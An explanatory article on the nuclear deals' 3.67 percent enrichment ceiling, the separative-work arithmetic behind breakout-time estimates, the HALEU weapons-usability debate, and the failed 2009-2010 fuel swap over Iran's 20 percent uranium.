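# The 3.67 percent enrichment ceiling and the elimination of Iran's 20 percent uranium

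## What does it mean to limit uranium by its percentage?

Enriching uranium means raising its share of one isotope, uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with a few percent of it, nuclear weapons need about 90 percent, and the same kind of machine can make both. Two agreements between Iran and six other governments therefore limited the percentage. Under the interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, and the 2015 deal lowered the ceiling to 3.67 percent for fifteen years. Iran began to exceed that ceiling in 2019 and had reached 60 percent by 2021. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that Iran's enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged, apart from one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never opened to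 inspection. As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

### Two isotopes

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies. Versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes, and they differ in weight. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234.

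The useful isotope is the rare one, uranium-235. A neutron of any speed can split its nucleus, which then releases more neutrons that can split neighbouring nuclei. Both reactors and bombs depend on this chain reaction. Only fast neutrons split uranium-238, and *Uranium Production*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that it cannot sustain a chain reaction. What a batch of uranium can do therefore depends heavily on how much of it is uranium-235.

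The enrichment level is the share of uranium-235 in uranium, expressed as a percentage by weight. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors checked both deals, defines it relative to all isotopes of the same element, so anything chemically bound to the uranium does not count. A hundred kilograms of natural uranium contains about 0.7 kg of uranium-235. The same weight contains 3.67 kg at 3.67 percent enrichment and 90 kg at 90 percent.

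Enrichment separates existing uranium into a portion richer in uranium-235 and a poorer one, so making a small amount of enriched uranium takes a large amount of natural uranium. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* reports that Iran's main plant at Natanz took in over 82 tonnes of uranium gas to produce 8,271 kg enriched to 3.5 percent, a ratio of roughly ten to one. By simple arithmetic, about half of the uranium-235 in the feed ended up in the product, and the rest stayed in the depleted uranium.

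### Centrifuges and cascades

The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically because they react in nearly the same way, so centrifuges separate them by weight. Operators first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. They feed the gas into a cylinder and spin it at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off the two portions as separate streams.

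A UF6 molecule weighs about 349 atomic units if it contains uranium-235 and about 352 if it contains uranium-238. Because this difference is less than 1 percent, a single centrifuge raises the percentage of uranium-235 only a little, so operators connect many centrifuges into a cascade. The slightly enriched stream goes forward to the next centrifuge and the depleted stream goes back to the previous one, according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. By 2006 one Iranian cascade of 164 centrifuges had produced uranium enriched to 3.6 percent, according to the World Nuclear Association.

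One cascade's product can also serve as another's feed. From 2010 Iran linked two cascades this way at its pilot plant at Natanz. The first enriched uranium from 3.5 percent to almost 20 percent. The second took the leftover gas from the first, enriched it to about 10 percent, and returned it to the first as additional feed. The final waste contained less than 1 percent uranium-235.

Iran made its 20 percent uranium with IR-1 centrifuges, the same basic model that made 3.5 percent uranium in the main plant next door. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, notes that gas centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium. The enrichment level depends on how operators connect the machines and what they feed in. Counting centrifuges shows how much enriching a country could do, but checking a limit on the level requires measuring the uranium or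 the gas in the pipes.

### The scale, and the line at 20 percent

Some reactors need no enrichment. Canada's Candu design runs on natural uranium, and the reactor Iran was building at Arak would have done so under its original design. Nearly all commercial power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, according to *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), a guide from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy. Some research reactors need much richer fuel. The Tehran Research Reactor, the most important of these in Iran's case, is a small, American-supplied reactor used for medical isotopes, and its fuel is enriched to just under 20 percent. Many advanced power reactors in development would use fuel enriched to between 5 and 19.75 percent.

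| Enrichment level | Formal class | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | Candu and some other heavy-water reactors |
| 3 to 5 percent | Low-enriched | Most power reactors |
| Just under 20 percent | Low-enriched | Some research reactors; many advanced designs |
| 60 percent | Highly enriched | No power reactor; the highest level at which Iran has built up a stock |
| About 90 percent | Highly enriched | Nuclear weapons; some naval reactors |

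Uranium enriched above its natural level but below 20 percent is formally classed as low-enriched, and uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. This is why fuel makers stop at 19.75 percent, and why "20 percent uranium" in the Iranian case nearly always means uranium slightly below 20 percent. The inspectors describe it in their reports as uranium enriched "up to 20 percent".

The 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is a convention. Batches at 19.75 and 20.25 percent behave almost identically, but inspectors treat them differently. The IAEA classes highly enriched uranium as "direct use" material, meaning that a weapon maker could use it without enriching it further. Low-enriched uranium is "indirect use" material, which needs more processing first. For planning inspections, the agency assumes that a state with all the necessary plants ready would need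 one to three weeks to turn highly enriched oxide into metal parts for a bomb, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. The agency also sets a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out the making of a bomb, at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched material and 75 kg in low-enriched material.

By these definitions, uranium enriched to 60 percent is already direct-use material. Weapon designers prefer about 90 percent, which people usually call weapon-grade, but a bomb is possible at lower enrichment.

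The percentage scale is also misleading. Most of the effort of enriching uranium to 90 percent comes before it reaches 20 percent, even though 20 is closer to 3.67 than to 90.

### Gas, oxide and the weight of the fluorine

How quickly someone could enrich a batch of uranium further depends on its chemical form as well as its current enrichment level. Centrifuges work only on gas, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains, so a separate conversion plant first turns uranium oxide from the mine into UF6. After enrichment, another plant turns the gas back into oxide, a solid that fuel makers can press into pellets or work into plates.

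A country with 20 percent uranium in the form of UF6 gas can feed it into a cascade the same day. If the uranium is an oxide, the country must first turn it back into UF6, a step known as reconversion. For a country with the right plant, this is only a delay, so both agreements dealt with the plant as well as the material. The interim deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), includes the phrase "No reconversion line." In the 2015 deal, *Annex I*, which contains the detailed nuclear commitments, bars Iran for fifteen years from building or operating facilities that turn fuel plates or scrap back into UF6.

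Chemical form also often causes confusion about weights, because about a third of the mass of UF6 is fluorine. The 2015 deal allowed Iran a stock of 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to 3.67 percent, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). At 3.67 percent, about 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235. Reading the limit as 300 kg of uranium overstates what Iran could hold by nearly half.

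Specialists also mix up the mass of uranium and the mass of uranium hexafluoride. A summary of the deal by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, gives the limit first as 300 kg of uranium and a few lines later as 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. The second is correct, and it contains 97 kg less uranium than the first. Any figure for an Iranian stock should therefore be labeled as one or the other.

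### Quality ceilings and quantity ceilings

A quality ceiling limits the grade of each batch, and a quantity ceiling limits the total. For example, a quality ceiling of 3.67 percent allows a store of 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.5 percent, which contains 35 kg of uranium-235, but forbids a single kilogram at 20 percent, which contains 200 grams. A quantity ceiling of 202.8 kg of enriched uranium, whatever its grade, would forbid the larger store and allow the smaller one.

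The ceiling rules out Iran's 20 percent stockpile, even though it contains so little uranium-235, because most of the work of enriching each kilogram to weapon grade has already been done. The ceiling keeps every kilogram far from weapon grade, but it does not limit the number of kilograms.

The Congressional Research Service reports that by January 2014, when the interim deal took effect, Iran had produced enough uranium enriched to up to 5 percent for as many as eight weapons, in theory, if it had enriched the material further. All the near-20 percent uranium it had ever made would have been enough for one, if it had all been in the form of gas. A 5 percent ceiling alone would have removed the near-20 percent uranium but left the larger stock in place. The 2015 deal limited the enrichment level to 3.67 percent and the stock to 300 kg of UF6, and also capped the number of working centrifuges.

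### The parties and the inspectors

In both deals, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other states were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union's foreign policy chief took part on behalf of the EU. This group is known as the E3/EU+3 in European documents and usually as the P5+1 in American ones, for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany. The interim deal was concluded in Geneva on 24 November 2013 and took effect on 20 January 2014. Its successor, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), dates from 14 July 2015, and the parties began to carry it out on 16 January 2016.

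The IAEA's task under both agreements was to measure, monitor and report, but it was not a party to either. It reported on the 2015 deal to its own Board of Governors and to the Security Council. Disputes about what the text required went to a Joint Commission made up of the parties.

IAEA inspectors had been working in Iran long before these negotiations. Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and concluded an inspection agreement with the IAEA in 1974. The treaty forbids Iran to make nuclear weapons and requires it to accept inspections, but sets no maximum enrichment level. The percentage limits were additional promises, which both deals call "voluntary measures", and each had an expiry date. In January 2016 the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had not enriched above 5 percent at any declared facility since the interim deal took effect, and its report that May found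 no enrichment above 3.67 percent.

### The levels by date

These are the levels that Iran was making, or that it had agreed not to exceed:

- **Before 2010:** about 3.5 percent, at Natanz.
- **February 2010:** just under 20 percent as well, with the Tehran Research Reactor as the stated purpose.
- **January 2014:** at most 5 percent, under the interim deal.
- **January 2016:** at most 3.67 percent, under the 2015 deal.
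- **2019:** up to 4.5 percent, a year after the United States had left the deal.
- **2021:** 20 percent again, and later that year 60 percent.

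## Why is 20 percent uranium so much closer to a bomb than 3.67 percent?

Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about 92 percent of that work. The centrifuges Iran could keep running under the 2015 deal would need about four months to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from 3.67 percent material, and about five weeks from 20 percent. These figures come from two equations, one for the material and one for the work.

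### The material and the work

Call the uranium that goes into an enrichment plant the feed (F), the enriched part that comes out the product (P), and the depleted part the waste (W). Write f, p and w for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. If nothing leaks, the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must both balance:

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

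F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

The second equation measures effort. It uses a "value function", which assigns a number to a kilogram of uranium according to how thoroughly someone has sorted it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. The work of enrichment is the value of everything that comes out of the plant, less the value of what went in:

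Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Because V is a pure number, separative work comes out in kilograms. A course note from MIT explains that a kilogram of separative work is a separative work unit, or SWU, and that the cost of an enrichment task is proportional to the number of SWU it takes. An SWU measures the work of separation, not an amount of uranium or energy. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, points out that the separative work required depends only on the three concentrations. A better centrifuge does more SWU in a year, but it doesn't change how many the task requires.

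Take 1 kg of 90 percent uranium, made from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with waste at 0.3 percent. The feed is (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or 218.2 kg, and the waste is 217.2 kg. The value function is 1.758 at 90 percent, 5.771 at 0.3 percent and 4.869 at the natural level. The work is then:

1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU

The kilogram of weapon-grade uranium contributes only 1.8 to that sum. Almost all the value is in the 217 kg of waste, because the plant mostly sorts uranium-238 away from a very small amount of uranium-235.

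### How much work is left at each level

A state could instead start with uranium it has already enriched. The table shows what it would need to make 1 kg of 90 percent uranium. For the enriched starting levels, the waste from this later step contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the same as natural uranium.

| Starting level | Starting uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of the 193 SWU already done |
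|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| 3.67 percent | 30 kg | 52 SWU | 73 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 kg | 43 SWU | 78 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 16 SWU | 92 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.1 SWU | 98 percent |

Setting the later waste at the natural level simplifies the arithmetic, because that waste can go back into the plant as ordinary feed and the work in the earlier and later steps always adds up to 193 SWU. It is also a reasonable guess about a state in a hurry, which would have little reason to extract more uranium-235 from its waste.

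Other analysts assume different waste levels and get different figures. Holdren keeps the waste at 0.3 percent throughout and aims for 93 percent. He finds that 71 percent of the work is already done at 5 percent enrichment, compared with 78 percent in the table, and 97 percent at 60 percent enrichment. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin with waste at 0.4 percent. He got 170.42 SWU per kilogram starting from natural uranium, 63.29 from 3.67 percent and 17.70 from 19.75 percent, which means about 63 percent of the work is done at 3.67 percent and 90 percent at 19.75. The share for 3.67 percent therefore depends on the assumptions and could be anywhere from the low sixties to the low seventies, while the share for 20 percent hardly changes.

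### Why most of the work is at the bottom

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment there are 26, at 5 percent 19, and at 20 percent only 4. At 90 percent there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Reaching 3.67 percent means removing more than 110 of the original 140 atoms, while going from 20 percent to 90 percent means removing fewer than four more.

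Enriching uranium from its natural level to 20 percent takes about as many passes through the machines as enriching it from 20 to 90 percent, but far more gas has to go through them. Each pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by roughly the same small factor, and that ratio rises about 35-fold between the natural level and 20 percent and 36-fold between 20 and 90 percent. To end up with 1 kg of weapon-grade uranium, a plant needs 218 kg of uranium if it starts at the natural level and 4.6 kg if it starts at 20 percent.

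In May 2019, when Iran was threatening to resume higher enrichment, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said publicly that reaching 20 percent is the hardest part and "the next steps are easier" (quoted in Henderson, 2019, *Iran's Deceptive Nuclear Messaging*). He was right, though most of the work comes even earlier than he suggested. Of the 193 SWU, about 140 go into reaching 3.67 percent, 37 into getting from there to 20 percent, and 16 into going beyond 20 percent.

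By the table's figures, reaching 5 percent takes 150 SWU, going from 5 to 90 percent takes 43, and going from 20 to 90 percent takes 16. Prasad (2024), in *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?*, plays down the difference between 5 and 20 percent by arguing that the last two amounts are both very small next to the first. But 43 SWU is not very small next to 150, and it is nearly three times 16. How much that difference matters depends on how long the work takes.

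### From kilograms to months

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Most estimates define "enough" as the IAEA's significant quantity, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that this quantity already allows for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture, and is not the smallest mass that can explode.

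The other input is the plant's capacity. Under the 2015 deal Iran could run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a March 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet by former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, puts each IR-1's actual performance at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. For all 5,060 machines, 4,500 SWU a year is a fair middle value.

| Starting level | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Work still to do | Time at 4,500 SWU a year |
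|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67 percent | 838 kg | 1,457 SWU | 3.9 months |
| 5 percent | 578 kg | 1,197 SWU | 3.2 months |
| 20 percent | 129 kg | 433 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 9 days |

The masses are of uranium, not of UF6.

Heinonen's estimates agree fairly well with this. He put the work needed, starting from natural uranium, at about 5,000 SWU. The roughly 9,000 IR-1s that Iran was then running would need six to seven months, or three months if Iran fed in its stock of 3.5 percent gas. The method in the table would give about two months for the second case, so he was either allowing for inefficiency or assuming leaner waste.

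A breakout time is hard to interpret without knowing how enriched the starting uranium is. Henderson (2019) cites a rule of thumb that 5,000 first-generation centrifuges can make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in about six months. At 1 SWU a year each, those centrifuges would need about 13 months starting from natural uranium and about three and a half months starting from 3.67 percent. Six months fits neither case, but it could be right for a state that had some enriched uranium, though not enough to make a whole bomb.

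The amount of starting material matters as much as its enrichment level. In the Washington Institute example, a plant with 6,000 SWU a year turns 19.75 percent uranium into 338 kg of 90 percent uranium in a year, enough for twelve significant quantities, or one a month. But that would take nearly 1.6 tonnes of 19.75 percent uranium, and all that Iran had made by January 2014 was about one bomb's worth. The one-month figure is reasonable for a first bomb, but Iran did not have enough material to keep up that rate.

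### What the arithmetic omits

All these estimates assume that the centrifuges run perfectly from the first day. The Washington Institute calls this unlikely, even without the sabotage that had repeatedly hit Iran's programme. Operators would also have to rearrange the centrifuges for higher enrichment, and the gas would take time to pass through them. These delays matter most for the shortest estimates, since two weeks of preparation would more than double a breakout time of nine days but barely change one of 14 months.

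Enrichment produces a gas, UF6, which the state must still turn into metal, shape, and fit into a working weapon design. Estimates of how long this would take Iran vary widely. Holdren, writing in May 2026, gives a range of a month to a year once the material is in hand, and the Washington Institute reports some estimates of two years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US negotiator Wendy Sherman told the Senate in October 2013 that Iran would need as much as a year to produce a weapon, including two or three months to make the uranium.

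Negotiators nevertheless concentrated on enrichment. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts widely regard obtaining the nuclear material as the hardest part of making a bomb. It is also the part inspectors can measure. They were present at the known enrichment plants, whereas metalwork and design can go on in an ordinary-looking building.

Heinonen argues that breakout time must be long enough to detect the violation and respond to it. He expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst if Iran did not try to hide the violation. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors might depend on swabs from surfaces in the plants, and he thought the laboratory results would take at least two months, with another month for a second round. These delays are a large part of the case against 20 percent uranium. According to the table, a state starting from 3.67 percent needs nearly four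 months to break out, which leaves a few weeks after the second round of results, while a state starting from 20 percent could finish before the first round came back.

### What a ceiling does by itself

The table also shows how changing the ceiling affects the work needed to make a bomb. Lowering it from 5 percent to 3.67 adds 260 SWU, or three weeks for a plant of 4,500 SWU a year. Raising it from 3.67 to 20 percent removes 1,024 SWU, or 70 percent of the remaining work, and cuts the time from 118 days to 35. The delay gained by lowering the ceiling from 5 percent is useful but small. The lower ceiling also means that a state needs 45 percent more uranium for each bomb, which matters if its stock is limited too.

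Without such a limit, a state can obey the ceiling and still accumulate enough uranium for many bombs. One bomb needs 838 kg of 3.67 percent uranium, or about 1.24 tonnes of UF6. Iran had between 7.5 and 8 tonnes of 3.5 percent UF6 in March 2015, according to Heinonen, or enough for about six bombs. None of it was above the interim deal's 5 percent ceiling. Heinonen calls this route, the slow growth of a permitted stock, "creep-out".

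A very large stock also shortens the work on each bomb, because the state can leave more uranium-235 in the waste. A bomb could therefore take less than the four months shown in the table.

Heinonen's fact sheet shows how limiting the stockpile could lengthen the time needed for a bomb, even with no change in enrichment level. A plant with 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges would need about nine months to produce enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, and between seven and eight months if it started with 500 kg of 3.5 percent UF6. If it started with the full 7.5 tonnes, it would need less than three months by the table's method.

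The 2015 deal's cap of 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent allowed Iran less than a quarter of the starting material for one bomb. If Iran had used that stock first and then switched to natural uranium, making enough material for a bomb would have taken just under 12 months at 4,500 SWU a year. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that negotiators calculated the 300 kg limit to give a breakout time of one year. The same 300 kg at 20 percent would have been more than enough to make the material for a bomb in five weeks, so the limits on quantity and enrichment worked only in combination.

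The percentages in the first table are the same for every plant, but the months depend on the number of machines. Holdren calculates that a large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 5 percent uranium a year, and that enriching it takes 146,000 SWU. A plant that can do that much work in a year could turn its own reactor fuel into material for one bomb in about three days, and a year's supply of the fuel is enough starting material for some 35 bombs. The plant's owner could keep to a 5 percent ceiling for decades, and the remaining barriers to a weapon would be the inspectors, the time needed to rearrange the machines, and the owner's intentions.

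The enrichment of the feed also affects how large a secret plant must be. Heinonen describes a state making low-enriched gas at a declared site and then moving it to a small secret one. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* says that richer stocks allow secret sites to be smaller and easier to hide. To finish in the same time, a plant fed with 20 percent uranium needs about a twelfth of the capacity of one fed with natural uranium, while one fed with 3.67 percent uranium needs a little over a quarter.

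### Is 20 percent a safe line?

The danger discussed so far is that 20 percent uranium is a short step from weapons-grade uranium. Since 2024, physicists and the nuclear industry have also argued in public over whether it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. The argument began over a reactor fuel called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) and has little to do with Iran. HALEU is enriched to more than ordinary reactor fuel but less than 20 percent. Some definitions start the range at 5 percent and others at 10.

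The line itself goes back to 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, recounts what happened. On advice from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lawrence Hafstad, reported that 10 percent uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon. He recommended exporting nothing above 20 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent he proposed to limit the total that any one country could hold, by the formula

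kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

where C is the enrichment level as a fraction. This allows 100 kg at 10 percent and 31 kg at 20 percent.

Hafstad's rule limited both the enrichment and the amount of uranium, with a lower limit on the amount at higher enrichment. The first American exports complied with it. The limit on the amount later lapsed, leaving the 20 percent enrichment threshold that the IAEA uses. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ignored the 20 percent limit and supplied about forty countries with reactors fueled by uranium enriched above 90 percent. The United States revived the limit for new reactors after India's 1974 nuclear test.

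In June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *Science* that dropping the quantity limit had been a mistake. The five authors included Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb test. Using a simple formula for explosive yield from the Manhattan Project and estimates from open sources, they concluded that uranium above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. They estimated that a weapon would take between several hundred and about 1,000 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent. Nobody had worried much about this while HALEU fuelled only small research reactors, but the US government was now paying for more than ten reactor designs whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. They called for a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review. They also proposed either keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent or guarding larger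 quantities as strictly as weapon-grade uranium.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors around the world had used such fuel for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It questioned whether the formula was useful, called the engineering highly complex, and objected to the United States redefining an international standard on its own. It especially criticized the article's statement that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", which it said no fact in the article supported.

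The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from reactors that held little of the material. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel made this point in an exchange of letters in *Science* in January 2025. According to Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, they replied that the existing standards date from an era of small quantities. They added that the United States had set the first limits on exports of the material and could reasonably lead again.

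Cosgrove and Read (2024) made a more damaging technical objection in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They argued that the formula was meant for much more highly enriched uranium and that some of its simplifying assumptions probably fail below 20 percent. Applied in the same way to 6 percent uranium, it would also predict a large explosion, so it cannot be used to distinguish a practical weapon from an impractical one. They also revisited the testimony of J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos whom the *Science* article cites. Mark told Congress in 1984 that one could imagine an explosion on paper with uranium as low as 10 percent, but he added that the penalties were "quite tremendous".

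Cosgrove and Read also objected to the *Science* article's one-sentence claim that a limit of 10 to 12 percent would let many designs go ahead with "only modest economic consequences". They traced it to the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors, which contained little about enrichment. Fast reactors, which do without the material other reactors use to slow their neutrons, need more than 12 percent enrichment if they run on uranium. The main alternative fuel is plutonium, which would hardly reduce the weapons risk.

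None of this shows that 19.75 percent uranium is harmless. Cosgrove and Read acknowledge that the difficulty is nearly impossible to quantify without classified information, and they do not object to a new study. Holdren considers a weapon at 20 percent theoretically possible but "hardly practical" because of the mass required. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) cites public reports from US national laboratories that describe direct use in a weapon as impractical but not impossible. He proposes the strictest protection for any quantity containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of material at 19.75 percent. This would bring back a rule like Hafstad's, with a looser limit.

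The National Nuclear Security Administration, the government body responsible for American nuclear weapons, planned a review of the question. Its head at the time, Hruby (2025), wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the agency was about to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Meanwhile, production has gone ahead. The World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* reports that the company Centrus had made more than 1,900 kg in Ohio by June 2026.

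The dispute matters little for a country with centrifuges. Even if Kemp and colleagues are right, a bomb made directly from 19.75 percent uranium would take several hundred kilograms of it, while 129 kg of 20 percent uranium, enriched further for five weeks, would yield enough weapon-grade material for a better bomb. Both IPFM and Kemp and colleagues put the lowest level at which uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction at about 6 percent. The 2013 and 2015 ceilings had the advantage of being below that level, so no quantity of uranium within them could be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

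## Why did Iran make 20 percent uranium, and why was it the first thing negotiators wanted gone?

Iran said it made 20 percent uranium to fuel the Tehran Research Reactor, which was running out of fuel when nobody would sell Iran more. By November 2013 Iran had made enough to run the reactor for about fifteen years, and it still held nearly half of the material as gas, ready for further enrichment. Negotiators wanted the 20 percent uranium gone first because it was the quickest route to a bomb, and because Iran could give it up without ending enrichment altogether.

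### A reactor short of fuel

The reactor originally ran on American fuel enriched to 93 percent. Argentina later converted it to use 19.75 percent uranium and supplied 115 kg of it in 1993, according to Fitzpatrick (2011) in *Containing the Iranian Nuclear Crisis*. In June 2009, with a year to eighteen months of fuel left, Iran asked the IAEA to find a new supplier.

Only Argentina and France made this kind of fuel. Argentina suspected Iran of directing the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, and France took a particularly hard line on Iran's nuclear programme. A UN Security Council resolution also barred trade in enriched uranium with Iran. Some American officials concluded that Iran expected a refusal. Gary Samore, then the White House coordinator for arms control, called the request "basically a ruse to justify higher enrichment levels" in an interview for the Belfer Center's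 *The Deal That Got Away*. That paper gives mainly the American side of the story, since Daniel Poneman, who co-wrote it, led the American delegation in the talks that followed.

### The fuel swap

Samore and his colleagues responded by proposing a swap, building on an idea from Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA. Iran would send Russia 1,200 kg of its 3.5 percent gas, about three-quarters of its stock. In return it would get about 120 kg of 19.75 percent uranium, which France would make into fuel. Iran had not yet made any 20 percent uranium, and the swap would have removed its reason for starting. It would also have left Iran without enough enriched uranium for a bomb, which requires roughly 1,200 kg of gas at the 3.5 percent level. At its production rate of the time, Iran would have needed about ten months to replace the gas it sent.

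Iran accepted the idea in principle in Geneva on 1 October 2009. When experts met in Vienna on 19 October to settle the details, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said France could not be trusted. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion and taken a 10 percent share in a French enrichment plant, which never delivered fuel to the Islamic Republic. The other delegations therefore added guarantees. The IAEA would take custody of the uranium, Russia would sign the contract and hire the French as subcontractors, and the United States would help make the old reactor safer. After three days the delegations had a text to take home. The United States, France and Russia approved it by the 23 October deadline, but Iran did not.

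The main obstacle was the order of the exchange. France needed about a year to make the fuel, during which Iran would have had neither the uranium nor the fuel. Iran proposed handing over 400 kg at a time, on its own soil, as each batch of fuel arrived. That would have kept all its uranium in Iran for the first year, while its centrifuges produced about another bomb's worth. In March 2010 Iran offered to keep the 1,200 kg under IAEA seal on Kish, an Iranian island, until the fuel came. Fitzpatrick objects that Iran could have broken the seals, as North Korea had done with its spent reactor fuel in 2003.

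Iranian politics also worked against the deal. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted it, but millions of people had protested his disputed re-election that June, and his rivals did not want to give him a diplomatic success. Even Mir Hossein Mousavi, the reformist who had run against him, accused him of surrendering Iran's nuclear rights. Samore blames the collapse entirely on these quarrels. Puneet Talwar, another White House official, places more emphasis on Iran's distrust of the West and its inflated idea of what its uranium was worth.

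### Enrichment begins

On 2 January 2010 Iran gave the other parties a month to accept its terms. On 9 February it began enriching uranium to 20 percent at the pilot plant at Natanz, although the IAEA had asked it to wait until inspectors could adjust their procedures. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), inspectors arrived the next day and found the plant already running. Ahmadinejad announced the first batch on 11 February, the anniversary of the revolution.

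Three days later Iran moved about 1,950 kg of low-enriched gas, nearly its whole stock, to the pilot plant. Crail calculated in *Iran Raising Uranium-Enrichment Level* that this could yield about 195 kg of 20 percent uranium. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said the reactor needed 1.5 kg a month. In March, Soltanieh said that Iran had moved so much only because the gas was all in one container, and that it had since moved the gas back. The later figures fit his explanation. The IAEA (2010) found that by 18 September Iran had fed in only 352 kg of low-enriched gas and produced 25.1 kg of 20 percent uranium.

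### The Tehran Declaration

In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to send its uranium abroad before receiving the fuel. The *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010) committed Iran to depositing 1,200 kg in Turkey within a month, once it had a written agreement with the United States, France, Russia and the IAEA. Those four parties would then have a year to deliver 120 kg of fuel. This was close to what President Obama had asked for in April, when he urged Brazil to press Iran to leave its uranium in Turkey while the fuel was being made.

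Iran's leaders, who had attacked the same sequence in October, now raised no objection. Fitzpatrick attributes this mainly to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's early endorsement of the deal. That explanation supports Samore's view that domestic politics had caused the first deal to fail. Fitzpatrick adds that Iran was trying to prevent new UN sanctions and now had enough uranium to export 1,200 kg and keep another 1,200 kg.

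The United States and its allies rejected the declaration partly because Iran's uranium stock had grown from about 1,600 kg in October to between 2,000 and 2,400 kg. The declaration also required Turkey to return the uranium at Iran's request if the other side broke the terms, and Fitzpatrick considered the one-year deadline for the fuel impossible to meet.

The declaration did not mention 20 percent enrichment either. In February Salehi had said Iran would stop it if other countries supplied the fuel. On the day of the declaration he said the swap and the enrichment were unrelated, and that the enrichment would continue. Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, complained that nobody had told him the deal depended on stopping it. Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* reports that American officials replied that they had raised the matter with Brazil and that Obama's letter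 was never meant as a full list of conditions. The Security Council adopted the new sanctions on 9 June.

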